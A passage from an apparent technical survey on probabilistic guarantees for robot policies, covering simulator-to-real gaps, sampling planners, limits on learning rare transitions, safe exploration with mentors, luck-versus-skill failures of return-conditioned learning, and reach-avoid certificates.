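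None of this helps with an outcome missing from the model. A construction that Kearns and Singh designed for learning does help. Their algorithm models only the states it has estimated well, and redirects every transition that leaves this set to one extra state that gives no reward and has no exit. They prove that a policy never does better in this reduced model than in the real world.

An engineer can likewise add a state for "anything else" and count it as a failure. If each attempted move has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in that state, and otherwise succeeds 90% of the time, the robot docks with probability at least 0.9967. The engineer can then no longer guarantee that the robot will dock, and still needs data to support the 1 in 1,000 figure.

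### How simulators compare with real robots

A simulator is also a model, whether an engineer builds it or a program learns it from recordings. Recent studies have run the same policies in simulators and on real robots, and often found large differences in the results.

Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a simulator of a low-cost robot arm and ran five policies in the simulator and on the real arm. The policies ranked in the same order in both, but every policy's success rate was higher in the simulator, by 9 to 31 percentage points. Most tasks allow 30 seconds at 30 actions per second, or 900 steps. By the simulation lemma, a model that misplaces as little as 1/2,400 of the probability at each step could produce a 31-point gap over 900 steps.

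Some simulators underestimate how often a policy succeeds. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy stacked dishes in 100% of real trials but 34% of simulated ones, and another succeeded in 40% of real trials but no simulated ones. The simulator again ranked the policies correctly on this task. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two policies, but a claim that a robot succeeds at least 90% of the time depends on how accurate the simulated success rate is.

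Simulators can also rank policies incorrectly. *DreamFAR* (2026) tested a learned simulator with 32 real and 32 simulated episodes for each combination of policy and task. The simulator usually overestimated progress, and it ranked the policies correctly on two of three tasks. Hickok also cites a comparison based on 1,115 real runs, in which rankings from SIMPLER, an established simulator, agreed only weakly with the real rankings.

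The best recent result comes from a learned simulator whose developers also modeled failures. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared the simulator's predictions with the real success rates of six policies over 90 sessions each, and found a correlation of 0.983. This suggests that leaving out failures causes part of the gap. However, the simulator received each policy's sequence of actions, so it only had to predict their effects. The correlation could also be high despite a constant error, for example if every prediction were 20 points too high.

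Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for such errors by running some of the simulated trials on the real robot too. Their estimate is

average simulated score + average of (real score − simulated score) over the paired trials.

If a policy scores 0.80 in simulation and does 0.15 worse on the real robot in the paired trials, its estimated real-world score is 0.65. In tests with 60 paired trials, the method reduced the number of real trials needed by 20–25% when the correlation between paired scores was 0.72 or 0.59. When the correlation was about −0.05, the method didn't reduce the number.

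The correction applies to the average score under the conditions of the paired trials. If the simulator lacks the stairwell and the robot doesn't fall in any of the 60 real trials, the correction doesn't account for falls.

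## What full exploration means and whether samples can deliver it

An and colleagues assume that the agent can "fully explore" the states within its reach. This requires the optimizer to examine every possible plan inside the agent's model, which we call search coverage. In machine learning, though, exploration usually means trying actions in the real world to find out what they do. Data coverage is how much of the world this experience has sampled. Search coverage can be complete even when the model has no information about a door that never opened while the robot was collecting data.

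A designer can improve search coverage with more computation and, if the model is finite, can check whether the search is complete. Improving data coverage takes more experience, and without outside knowledge nobody can tell how much is enough.

### Planners that sample their plans

The simplest sampling planner uses random shooting. It draws N action sequences at random and picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

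Suppose a robot has to pass ten junctions, turning left or right at each. Only ten right turns in a row lead to the dock, and the robot can't go back after a wrong turn. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible plans, so the chance that N random plans all miss the route is

(1 − 1/1,024)^N.

*LeWorldModel* uses 30 rounds of 300 plans, or 9,000 in total. The table shows how random shooting would do with the same number.

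| Junctions | Possible plans | Chance that 9,000 random plans all miss the route |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.00015 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.76 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 0.991 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 0.99999 |

Random shooting also wastes effort by drawing the same plans repeatedly. With 20 junctions, a planner that checks every plan once is certain to find the route within 1,048,576 checks. Random shooting would still miss it about 5% of the time after drawing three times as many plans.

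The cross-entropy method is often more efficient, because each batch builds on the last. But this helps only if plans similar to the best one also score well. In a version of the ten-junction example, each left turn gives a reward of 1 and the dock gives 9999. The planner draws 300 plans, keeps the best 30, and in the next round makes each turn as often as those 30 plans did. The first batch has about a 25% chance of including the route to the dock. If it doesn't, the best 30 plans turn left about 77% of the time, and the chance that a new plan turns right at every junction falls from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 2 million, then keeps falling in later rounds. Over all 30 rounds, the planner misses the dock about 75% of the time, even though random shooting with the same number of plans would almost always find it. A larger reward at the dock wouldn't help, because the reward has no effect unless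 a plan collects it.

An and colleagues state that an agent with a random optimizer always has a probability below one of reaching its goal by the deadline. This is true at the junctions, but not in a corridor with no turnings, where every plan leads to the goal. Their statement also doesn't apply to eventual arrival. In a finite deterministic world without traps, there is always some chance that every plan in a batch starts with the same move along a shortest route, and the agent then has to take that move. By the block argument, it eventually arrives with probability one. But with 300 plans and two possible moves, that chance could be as low as 1 in 10⁹⁰ per step, so this guarantee has no practical value.

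A search can be complete without listing every plan. Breadth-first search works outward from the starting state and examines each state only once. In a warehouse of 100 × 100 squares, it finds a shortest route after examining at most 10,000 squares, although there are about 10⁶⁰ plans of 100 steps. A robot arm whose joints can take any angle has infinitely many states, so its planner has to divide them into cells or examine only a sample.

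### A transition that never shows up

Now suppose an engineer has a policy and wants to prove that the robot will eventually reach its goal with probability one. The engineer doesn't know the transition probabilities but can watch the robot take as many steps as necessary. Akshay and colleagues prove that no procedure can do this reliably if it must choose the number of samples based only on the number of states, the number of actions and the allowed error.

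Their example has three states. In its simplest version, a robot goes from its starting state to a door. On each attempt, the door opens with probability q and the robot reaches its goal. Otherwise, the robot stays where it is. The robot eventually gets through with probability one if q is above zero, but never does if q is zero, meaning the door is locked. Until the door first opens, the robot's records are the same in both cases.

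The chance that an unlocked door stays shut for N attempts is (1 − q)^N. For this to be at most δ, the allowed error, the engineer needs

N ≥ log δ / log(1 − q).

| Chance that the door opens, per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it open |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

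Making the attempts in the last row would take 95 years at one per second. The number of attempts needed grows without limit as q shrinks, and the engineer can't tell which row applies because they don't know q.

The published proof assumes that a learner can't find a correct ranking supermartingale before it has seen the door open, but in this small example it could guess one. Scores of 2 for the start, 1 for the door and 0 for the goal fall on average at every step for any q above zero, so a learner that always gave these scores would be right whenever the door can open.

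A slightly larger example, not in the paper, rules out guessing. Two rooms, A and B, each have a door that rarely opens. In one world, B's door leads to A and A's door leads to the goal, so a valid score must be higher in B. In the other world, the rooms swap roles and the score must be higher in A. Before either door opens, the agent can't tell which world it is in, and no score is valid in both. The theorem therefore holds, although the paper's example doesn't quite prove it.

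Akshay and colleagues show that checking a proposed proof is no easier. The scores 2, 1 and 0 are valid if the door can open and invalid if it is locked, and an inspector who has only seen it stay shut can't tell whether it is locked.

A harmful transition can stay hidden in the same way. If each attempted move has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sending the warehouse robot down the stairwell, an engineer needs about 3,000 attempts, or 900 trips, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Before then, the records may look just like those of a warehouse with no stairwell.

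### Why a deadline makes learning possible

Earlier work had found the same obstacle for agents that learn their own policies. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) studied goals in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for statements such as "eventually reach the dock" and "never fall". They asked when a learner can be "probably approximately correct" (PAC), meaning that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a policy whose chance of success is within a chosen margin of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on the size of the world, the margin and δ, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

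They proved that such a learner exists only for goals whose success or failure is certain after a fixed number of steps. "Reach the dock within 100 steps" is such a goal. "Eventually reach the dock" and "never fall" are not, because a robot that hasn't docked or fallen yet might still do so.

The proof compares two worlds in which an agent has two actions. One action leads to the goal with probability q per attempt, the other leads to a trap with the same probability, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two worlds differ only in which action is which. Until the agent leaves its starting state, it can only guess, and a guess is right half the time. To keep its chance of choosing the wrong action at or below δ in both worlds, it needs at least

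log(2δ) / log(1 − q)

samples, or about 2,300 if q is 0.001 and δ is 5%.

With a deadline, very rare transitions hardly matter. If q is one in a million, the right action reaches the goal within 100 steps in only about one of 10,000 runs, so choosing the wrong action barely lowers the chance of success. Without a deadline, the same mistake lowers that chance from one to zero.

Yang and colleagues also ran existing learning algorithms on this example, with q between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. With enough samples the algorithms found a good policy, but the number they needed for a 90% chance of finding one kept growing as q fell.

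Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently reached the same conclusion in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, both for goals of eventually reaching a target and for goals of always staying safe. They also showed that a model with arbitrarily small errors can lead to a policy that is worthless in the real world.

For example, suppose a robot on a ledge can stand still, which is perfectly safe, or jump toward a platform that is out of reach. Its learned model gives each action a one-in-a-million chance of the opposite result. Under this model, a robot that stands still forever will eventually fall with probability one, while a jump has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching permanent safety. A planner that maximizes the chance of staying safe forever therefore makes the robot jump, and it falls. If the planner only had to keep the robot safe for 100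 steps, the same model would give standing still a 99.99% chance of success, and the robot would stay put.

### Assuming that no transition is too rare

A guarantee becomes possible again if the engineer knows p_min, a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. Suppose p_min is 0.01. If an outcome hasn't appeared in 299 attempts at an action, the engineer can rule it out with 95% confidence, because any possible outcome had at least a 95% chance of appearing by then.

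Akshay and colleagues combine this assumption with their transfer theorem to show that an engineer can learn a proof of eventual arrival from a limited number of samples. The number depends on

D / (p_min/2)^D,

where D is, as before, the length of the longest of the shortest paths to the goal. In the noisy warehouse, this quantity is 24,000. With ten positions instead of three, it is about 100 trillion. The required number of samples is a polynomial in this quantity, so it also grows exponentially with D. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this. The learner also doesn't know D in advance, so may have to assume the worst case, in which the path visits every state.

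Researchers disagree about how reasonable it is to assume that p_min is known. Akshay and colleagues call the assumption mild. Svoboda, Bansal and Chatterjee (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Reachability Specifications*, object that a learner in an unknown environment isn't supposed to know such details of that environment. Palasamudram and colleagues also consider p_min typically unknown.

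It's easiest to find p_min in a system that someone designed to be random. If a computer protocol tosses a virtual coin to decide which device sends first, its designer can read the probabilities from the code. No code specifies the probability that a wheel slips on a warehouse floor or that a child runs into a street. An engineer can't get p_min from data alone either, because a transition rarer than any seen so far might exist.

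Safety arguments usually try to show that a fall is rare. To justify p_min, an engineer has to show that a fall is either impossible or not too rare. It would be strange to argue, for example, that a robot either never falls or falls at least once in 1,000 attempts. For a stairwell, the engineer would do better to make a fall provably impossible, for instance by putting up a barrier, but the proof would then rest on a fact about the building rather than on the robot's samples.

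The value of p_min also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Suppose a move is equally likely to end anywhere along a one-meter stretch. Each possible next state has probability 0.1 if states are 10 cm long, but only 0.001 if they are 1 mm long. With Gaussian noise on an unlimited floor, the probability of landing in a state approaches zero as its distance from the robot grows, so no p_min exists.

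### Choosing how long success may take

Svoboda and colleagues replace p_min with a limit ℓ that the user can choose without knowing anything about the world. The limit applies to what they call a policy's "expected conditional distance", the average number of steps it takes to reach the goal, counting a run that never arrives as zero steps. With high probability, the learner finds a policy whose chance of success is close to the best that any policy within the limit can achieve.

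In practice, ℓ works like a flexible deadline, so the choice of ℓ affects what the guarantee means. The detour around the stairwell takes about 5.6 steps on average and is certain to succeed eventually. If the user sets ℓ to 4, the guarantee no longer compares the learned policy with one that always takes the detour, so the learner may send the robot past the stairwell without violating the guarantee. If ℓ is large enough to include a policy with the best possible chance of success, the guarantee covers the original problem, but the user can't know in advance how large that is.

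Svoboda and colleagues also prove that learning time must grow at least in proportion to this distance. In their example, the only decision that matters is between an action that leads to the goal and one that leads to a trap. The agent takes ℓ − 1 steps on average to reach this decision, and until then it can only guess which action is right.

The paper's algorithm is efficient in theory, because the number of samples it needs grows as a polynomial. But that polynomial includes the sixth powers of the number of states and of one over the margin. For the four-state noisy warehouse, with a margin of 0.1 and ℓ at 3.33, these and the other main terms multiply to about 300 billion, before constants and logarithms. This is only an upper bound, and the paper reports no experiments showing how many samples the method needs in practice.

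### Guessing p_min again and again

Palasamudram and colleagues don't ask the user for any such number. Their algorithm works in stages, and in stage k it uses 1/2^k as its guess for p_min. It uses the same value for the margin and the allowed error, so all three halve from one stage to the next. In each stage it runs many simulations, updates its model, and chooses the policy that has the best chance of reaching the goal under that model.

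The guesses eventually drop below the true p_min, and from then on each stage finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability. A finite world has only finitely many policies that assign a fixed action to each state, so there is a gap between the best chance of success and the next best. Once the margin for near-optimality is smaller than this gap, any such policy that is nearly optimal must be optimal. The failure probabilities allowed at each stage have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages fail, and after some stage every policy the algorithm produces is optimal.

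Nobody can tell from the algorithm's output when it has reached that stage. In the noisy warehouse, the guess becomes valid at stage 4, when it is 1/16. If the chance of falling down the stairwell is 1 in 1,000, the guess becomes valid at stage 10, and if the chance is one in a million, at stage 20. The margin also has to be smaller than the gap. Palasamudram and colleagues give a formula for the smallest possible gap, but it is so conservative that even for the noisy warehouse it guarantees a small enough margin only from stage 78.

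The algorithm did much better in tests. In ten runs on each of nine standard benchmarks, the success rate of its policies typically settled by stage 2. In one benchmark, a resource-sharing problem, the upper and lower bounds on the chance of success started to converge only around stage 16, so the algorithm had found an optimal policy long before the bounds could be used to confirm it.

The researchers could tell when a policy was optimal because they knew the right answers for their benchmarks. In an unknown world, a policy might stay the same for ten stages and then change when the algorithm observes a rarer transition.

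### When trying everything is fatal

All these learning methods let the agent return to its starting state at any time. A simulator can do this, but a robot that has fallen down a stairwell can't. The algorithm that Palasamudram and colleagues use also keeps choosing random actions with a fixed probability. If a real robot did this on every trip past a stairwell, it would eventually fall with probability one.

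*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent has two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. If the agent can learn only by trying them, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee a good result.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study very thorough learners called "asymptotically optimal" agents. In any world a computer could simulate, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it is. This requirement is weak, since an agent stuck in a trap meets it by doing as well as it can there. Yet the paper proves that such an agent will, with probability one, either be destroyed or become "incapacitated", meaning that it loses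 the ability to destroy itself.

Suppose the agent stopped trying some action, such as jumping off a roof. Its experience would be consistent with a world in which one more jump brings the maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, the agent must jump again. It must therefore keep trying everything that remains possible. If each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying it, one of them eventually will. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real world yields nearly maximal rewards forever, because an agent that had found one could stop exploring.

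The result depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable world. An agent with good reasons to rule out a reward for falling doesn't have to test it. An agent can also accept that it may be missing something. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs, may stop exploring when the risk no longer seems worthwhile. They consider this reasonable, even though AIXI is not asymptotically optimal.

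Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. It asks the mentor to choose an action when it expects to learn a lot from the result, and otherwise takes the action that looks best given its own beliefs. They prove that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often. They tested it in a simulated 10 × 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of being a trap. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, and it asked for help on about 7% of steps. However, they don't guarantee that Mentee is safe overall, because it could still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

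*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* had already used a similar idea in worlds with finitely many states. Its agent takes an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. A real robot may never be in exactly the same state twice, so it needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to similar situations.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. They show that even then, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking for help at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior comes from a known family of policies that is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often while the difference between its total chance of catastrophe and the mentor's shrinks toward zero. The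 2025 paper extends this result to earning rewards as well as avoiding catastrophe.

Learning from a mentor can still be extremely slow. In the 2025 paper, the bound on the agent's average shortfall per step shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With ten numbers, reducing this bound tenfold takes 10²² times as many steps. The guarantee is also only relative to the mentor's performance. If the mentor doesn't know about a loose floor panel and sends the robot across it, a robot that learns to take the same route still meets the guarantee.

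## Learning methods that mistake luck for skill

A robot can also learn without a mentor, by imitating its own most successful past runs. This method relies on An and colleagues' assumption that the world is deterministic, so that an action that worked once will work again. When outcomes are random, some past successes were luck, and a robot that imitates them can choose badly no matter how much data it has.

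### Imitating runs that turned out well

The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, from 2021. It is a neural network of the kind that powers language models, and it trains on records of past runs. For each step of a run, it learns to predict the next action from the recent states and actions and the return, which is the total reward the run went on to collect. To use the trained network, an operator sets a high target return, and the robot takes the action the network predicts. After each step, the target falls by the reward the robot received. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the network estimates which action would probably come next in a successful run, not how valuable an action is.

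Other versions are given a goal instead of a return, and *RvS* (2021) describes both kinds in one framework. In upside-down reinforcement learning, a command can combine a goal with a number of steps, such as "reach the dock in five steps". Goal-conditioned supervised learning fixes the number of steps and varies only the goal. Both methods relabel past runs with the goals they reached. If a robot set out for dock A but ended up at dock B, its run becomes an example of how to reach dock B.

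Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what a perfectly trained network does with unlimited data. If β is the policy that produced the records and z is the requested outcome, the probability that the agent takes action a in state s is

β(a | s) × P(z | s, a) / P(z | s).

The agent therefore favors actions that often led to z, but also actions that were simply common in the records.

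Suppose half of the warehouse robot's recorded trips went past the open stairwell, where the robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling on each trip, and half took the detour. The table shows what the robot does when an engineer requests different outcomes.

| Requested outcome | Best route | How often the robot takes it | Chance of success | Best possible chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dock within 3 steps | Past the stairwell | 100% | 0.729 | 0.729 |
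| Dock within 5 steps | Past the stairwell | 63% | 0.84 | 0.988 |
| Dock at any time | Detour | 50.1% | 0.998 | 1 |

In the last row, the robot still goes past the stairwell on half its trips because almost all the recorded trips by either route succeeded. More records of the same kind wouldn't change this.

### A gamble that happened to pay

The mistake can reduce the agent's reward much more. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which an agent chooses once among three actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. One gamble gives 1 half the time and −6 the other half, averaging −2.5. The third action is another gamble with a negative average reward, and it never gives exactly 1. The records contain each action equally often.

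Now someone asks the agent for a payoff of 1. Of the recorded runs that paid 1, two-thirds took the safe action and one-third gambled and won. The agent copies these proportions, so its average payoff is

⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

The agent could have received a reward of 1 every time. It imitates only runs that ended with a reward of 1, so losing gambles don't affect its choice.

Asking the agent for a higher payoff can make things worse. If the winning gamble paid 2 instead of 1, every run with a payoff of 2 would be a gamble that won, so an agent asked for 2 would always gamble and would average −2.

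Paster and colleagues prove exactly when an agent of this kind can reliably deliver a requested outcome. After any given history of states and actions, the next state must have the same probabilities in the runs that achieved the outcome as in all the runs. The noisy warehouse without a stairwell does not meet this condition if the request is to dock in three steps. Moves fail one time in ten overall, but they never fail in the runs that docked in three steps. If the robot copies the actions from those runs, its own moves will still fail one time in ten.

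### How close to deterministic the world must be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method works well under three conditions:

- Each action has one usual result, and the probability of any other next state or reward is at most ε.
- From every starting state, at least a share α of the recorded runs achieved the target return.
- The target falls by exactly the reward received at each step.

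If a run lasts H steps and each reward is between 0 and 1, the agent's average return falls short of the target by at most

ε(1/α + 2)H².

With a suitable target, the agent's average falls short of the best possible average by at most ε(1/α + 3)H². In a fully deterministic world, ε is zero, so the agent does as well as possible.

The bound is useful only when there is very little randomness. If a tenth of the recorded runs achieved the target, and an engineer wants to guarantee a shortfall of at most 10% of the maximum return, ε can be at most about 1 in 13,000 for runs of 100 steps. The limit falls to about 1 in 117,000 for runs of 900 steps, the length of most tasks in Hickok's robot-arm benchmark.

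Many tasks will go better than this worst case, but the paper includes problems where the bound is tight up to a constant factor. In another example, a good action succeeds 99% of the time but appears in only 1% of the records, and a bad action succeeds 1% of the time and makes up the other 99%. Each action accounts for half of the successes, so an agent that imitates the successes chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of runs. That is far better than the 2% in the records, but always choosing the good action would give 99%.

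Return-conditioned methods can need a lot of data even in a deterministic world. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a problem in which such a method needs about 10^(H/2) recorded runs, where H is the number of steps in a run, because whole runs with a high return are so rare. Methods that estimate the value of each action can combine good parts of different runs, which return-conditioned methods can't do in general.

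### Goals reached by accident

Relabeling causes a separate problem. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) studies agents that repeatedly collect new runs, relabel them and train on them. The example has two goals and one action aimed at each. Each action reaches its intended goal with probability p and the other goal otherwise. The agent receives each goal as a command equally often.

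Suppose p = 0.6 and the agent begins by choosing at random. In 60% of the runs that end at the first goal, the agent took the action aimed at it. In the remaining 40%, it took the other action and got there by accident. Relabeling treats all of these runs as good examples. The new policy therefore takes the right action 60% of the time and reaches the requested goal with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The next round produces the same proportions, so the agent stays at 52%. Even an agent that starts with the best policy, which succeeds 60% of the time, drops to 52% after one round.

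| Chance that an action reaches its own goal | Success with the best policy | Success after relabeling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.52 |

When randomness is low, the loss is small in absolute terms, but the agent fails about twice as often as it needs to. Štrupl and colleagues prove that such an algorithm can't settle on the best policy if two goals require different final actions and every action has some chance of reaching either goal.

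The result is different if the agent works on one goal and repeatedly imitates only the runs that reached it. Each round multiplies the odds of the right action by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and after ten rounds the agent takes it 98% of the time. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that repeated imitation of success approaches the best possible performance in a broad class of MDPs, including stochastic ones. The proof assumes that each round uses the exact values of the current policy, and it covers only actions that the original policy sometimes took. So some methods that imitate success can still work despite randomness, but a Decision Transformer trained once on old records completes only one round.

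Many rounds may be necessary. When the robot chooses between the stairwell and the detour, each round multiplies its odds of choosing the stairwell by 0.9967. Starting from equal odds, it needs about 1,380 rounds before it takes the detour 99% of the time.

In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) proves that a single exact round of success conditioning never lowers the success rate, provided that "success" means what the designer wants. If the designer counts any run above some score as a success, performance can fall. In one of Russo's examples, 99 actions have an average reward of 0.5 but usually give close to 0 or 1, and one action reliably gives about 0.9. A moderately high threshold favors the reliable action, but a threshold very close to 1 favors the volatile ones and makes the agent worse than the policy it learned from.

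### Adding noise in experiments

In *Is Conditional Generative Modeling All You Need for Decision-Making?*, Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022) tested how randomness affected one such method, their Decision Diffuser. It generates a sequence of future states consistent with a high return, then infers which action leads to the first of them. In simulation, a gripper had 60 steps to push a cube onto a target. At each step, the simulator had probability p of replacing the chosen action with a random one. The researchers collected a separate set of a million transitions for each value of p and averaged the success rates over five training runs.

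| Random actions, p | Decision Diffuser | Diffuser (an earlier planner) | Conservative Q-learning | Plain imitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84.7% | 72.4% | 73.2% | 55.2% |
| 0.05 | 77.3% | 63.2% | 61.8% | 49.3% |
| 0.10 | 53.2% | 52.3% | 51.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.15 | 41.3% | 41.6% | 42.2% | 15.1% |

Ajay and colleagues say the Decision Diffuser's performance declined because it confused good luck with good actions. The table is consistent with that explanation but can't confirm it. Random actions make the task harder for any agent, and plain imitation, which isn't conditioned on a high return, lost an even larger share of its successes. Conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, also declined. The clearest sign of a weakness specific to the Decision Diffuser is that its lead over conservative Q-learning fell from 11.5 points without noise to zero at the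 highest noise level.

Paster and colleagues isolated the fault better with experiments in a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random. A Decision Transformer won at most 57% of games, and it did no better with 5 million frames of data than with 5% of that amount.

### Separating luck from skill

Paster and colleagues propose a fix called ESPER, in which the agent is asked for an average return instead of a single run's return. ESPER first learns to group the recorded runs so that a run's group helps predict what the agent did but not how the environment responded. It then labels each run with its group's average return and trains a Decision Transformer on these labels. In the gambling example, each group could contain the runs in which the agent took one particular action. Only the safe action's group has an average return of 1, so an agent asked for 1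 always takes the safe action.

In the gambling task, ESPER and conservative Q-learning both averaged 1.0, while the ordinary Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. ESPER won 81% of games of 2048, compared with 70% for conservative Q-learning. ESPER needs a reasonably good model of the environment to form its groups, and the researchers warn that its training can be sensitive to the settings.

*Uncertainty-Aware Decision Transformer for Stochastic Driving Environments* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2023) introduces UNREST, a system that avoids modeling the environment because traffic is hard to predict. UNREST predicts the return twice, with and without the latest state as input. If the two predictions differ greatly, chance had a large effect at that step. UNREST then ignores the return and imitates the expert driver, so at uncertain steps it has only the expert's example to follow. Elsewhere it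 counts rewards only up to the next uncertain stretch. In the CARLA driving simulator, it beat strong alternatives by 5.2 points of driving score in familiar scenarios and 6.5 in new ones.

### Robot policies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still propose the original method for highly random environments. In *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026), a Decision Transformer controls traffic signals to clear a path for emergency vehicles, and a dispatcher sets the target return. The paper reports that the target drifted outside the range of the training data in fewer than 2% of episodes, even at extreme settings. This check doesn't detect luck, because a target within that range may come from runs when traffic happened to be light.

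The company Physical Intelligence uses a value estimate to train a robot policy that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, train a network to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. They use its predictions to label each recorded action by whether it improved the robot's prospects by more than a set threshold. The policy learns from all the actions and their labels, and at run time it is given the "good" label as an input so that it produces good actions.

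The network's prediction averages over many runs, which removes much of the luck. But the label also depends on what happened in the steps just after the action. A careless grasp that happens to work improves the robot's prospects, so it may get a good label. The training more than doubled the rate at which the robot completed some of the hardest tasks. But the baselines didn't include a policy conditioned directly on a high return, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from removing luck.

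The company's next model partly returns to labels for whole runs. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) labels each training episode with its length and a quality score from 1 to 5, and marks the segments that contain mistakes. An operator can ask for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes. These labels help the model learn from a mixture of good and bad data. But a shirt may fold quickly because it happened to land flat, so a request for speed could favor actions that only sometimes work. The risk depends on how much of the variation in the labels comes from chance.

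### The case that robots are nearly deterministic

Supporters of these methods can answer that many robot tasks involve little randomness. A motor usually does what the controller tells it to, and a block pushed the same way usually moves the same way. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, note that this was part of the reason researchers used the methods outside deterministic worlds. They prove that agents stay close to the best performance if the world is close enough to deterministic. For the basic algorithm with unlimited rounds, the proof covers only some special cases, but a version that mixes in some random actions needs no such restriction. They also show that away from deterministic worlds, a tiny change in the transition probabilities can make performance jump.

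The theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues allows starting positions to vary at random, which suits robots that find objects in different places. But the robot must be able to observe the difference. If two boxes look identical but one is much heavier, the robot can't tell which of two results a push will have. Paster and colleagues point out that this kind of hidden information makes many real tasks stochastic, including driving, and that standard benchmarks hide the problem because most are nearly deterministic.

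An engineer who wants to rely on the defense can first use existing records to compare what followed the same action, taken in the same situation, in high-scoring runs and in all runs. If a grasp held in 99% of the high-scoring runs but only 80% of all runs, the high scores partly reflect luck.

Measuring ε directly is harder. The engineer has to return the robot to the same observed state, repeat the same action, and count how often the result differs from the usual one. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 1 in 13,000 for just one state and action would take about 39,000 repetitions, all with the usual result. A real arm never stops in exactly the same position twice, so ε would be 1 under the theorem's literal definition, and the engineer also has to decide which differences count.

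The share α is easy to count for a given target, but a more ambitious target usually makes it smaller and the guarantee weaker. The most direct test is to request several returns and compare each with the average return the robot then achieves. If the robot achieves a smaller fraction of the requested return as the target rises, the highest scores in its records were probably partly due to luck.

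## Guarantees that state a probability

No one can guarantee that a robot that has to pass an open stairwell will reach its dock, but an engineer may be able to prove that it will with probability at least 0.99. Such a proof gives a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, which is the chance that the robot reaches its goal without first entering an unsafe state. The engineer doesn't need to calculate the exact probability.

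### How a reach-avoid certificate works

A reach-avoid certificate is a score V, with one value for each state, that meets four conditions:

- V(s) ≥ 0 for every state s.
- V(s) ≤ 1 for every starting state.
- V(s) ≥ β for every unsafe state, where β is a number above 1.
- For every state outside the goal where V(s) is below β, the average of V at the next state is at most V(s) − ε, where ε is a fixed number above zero.

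If such a score exists, the reach-avoid probability is at least

1 − 1/β.

To see why, we can follow the score along a run until the robot reaches the goal or the score reaches β. Until then, the score falls on average. By Ville's inequality, which also gave the bounds for barrier functions, the chance that the score ever reaches β is at most its starting value divided by β, which is at most 1/β. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with $1 and never gets favorable odds has at most a 1% chance of ever holding $100. The run can't continue forever, because a nonnegative score can't keep falling by ε on average. So with probability at least 1 − 1/β, the robot reaches the goal before the score reaches β, and therefore without entering an unsafe state.

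With β = 100 the guarantee is 99%, and with β = 1,000 it is 99.9%. No finite β gives probability one.

The fourth condition is the one that defines a ranking supermartingale, but it applies only where the score is below β. So a reach-avoid certificate, unlike a ranking supermartingale, can exist even if the model includes a trap, as long as the trap has a score of at least β.

On each attempt, the warehouse robot beside the stairwell moves forward with probability 0.9 and falls with probability 0.001. Let V be the distance to the dock divided by 3, and let the bottom of the stairs have a score of 250.

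| Distance to the dock | V now | Average V after one attempt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1 | 0.949 |
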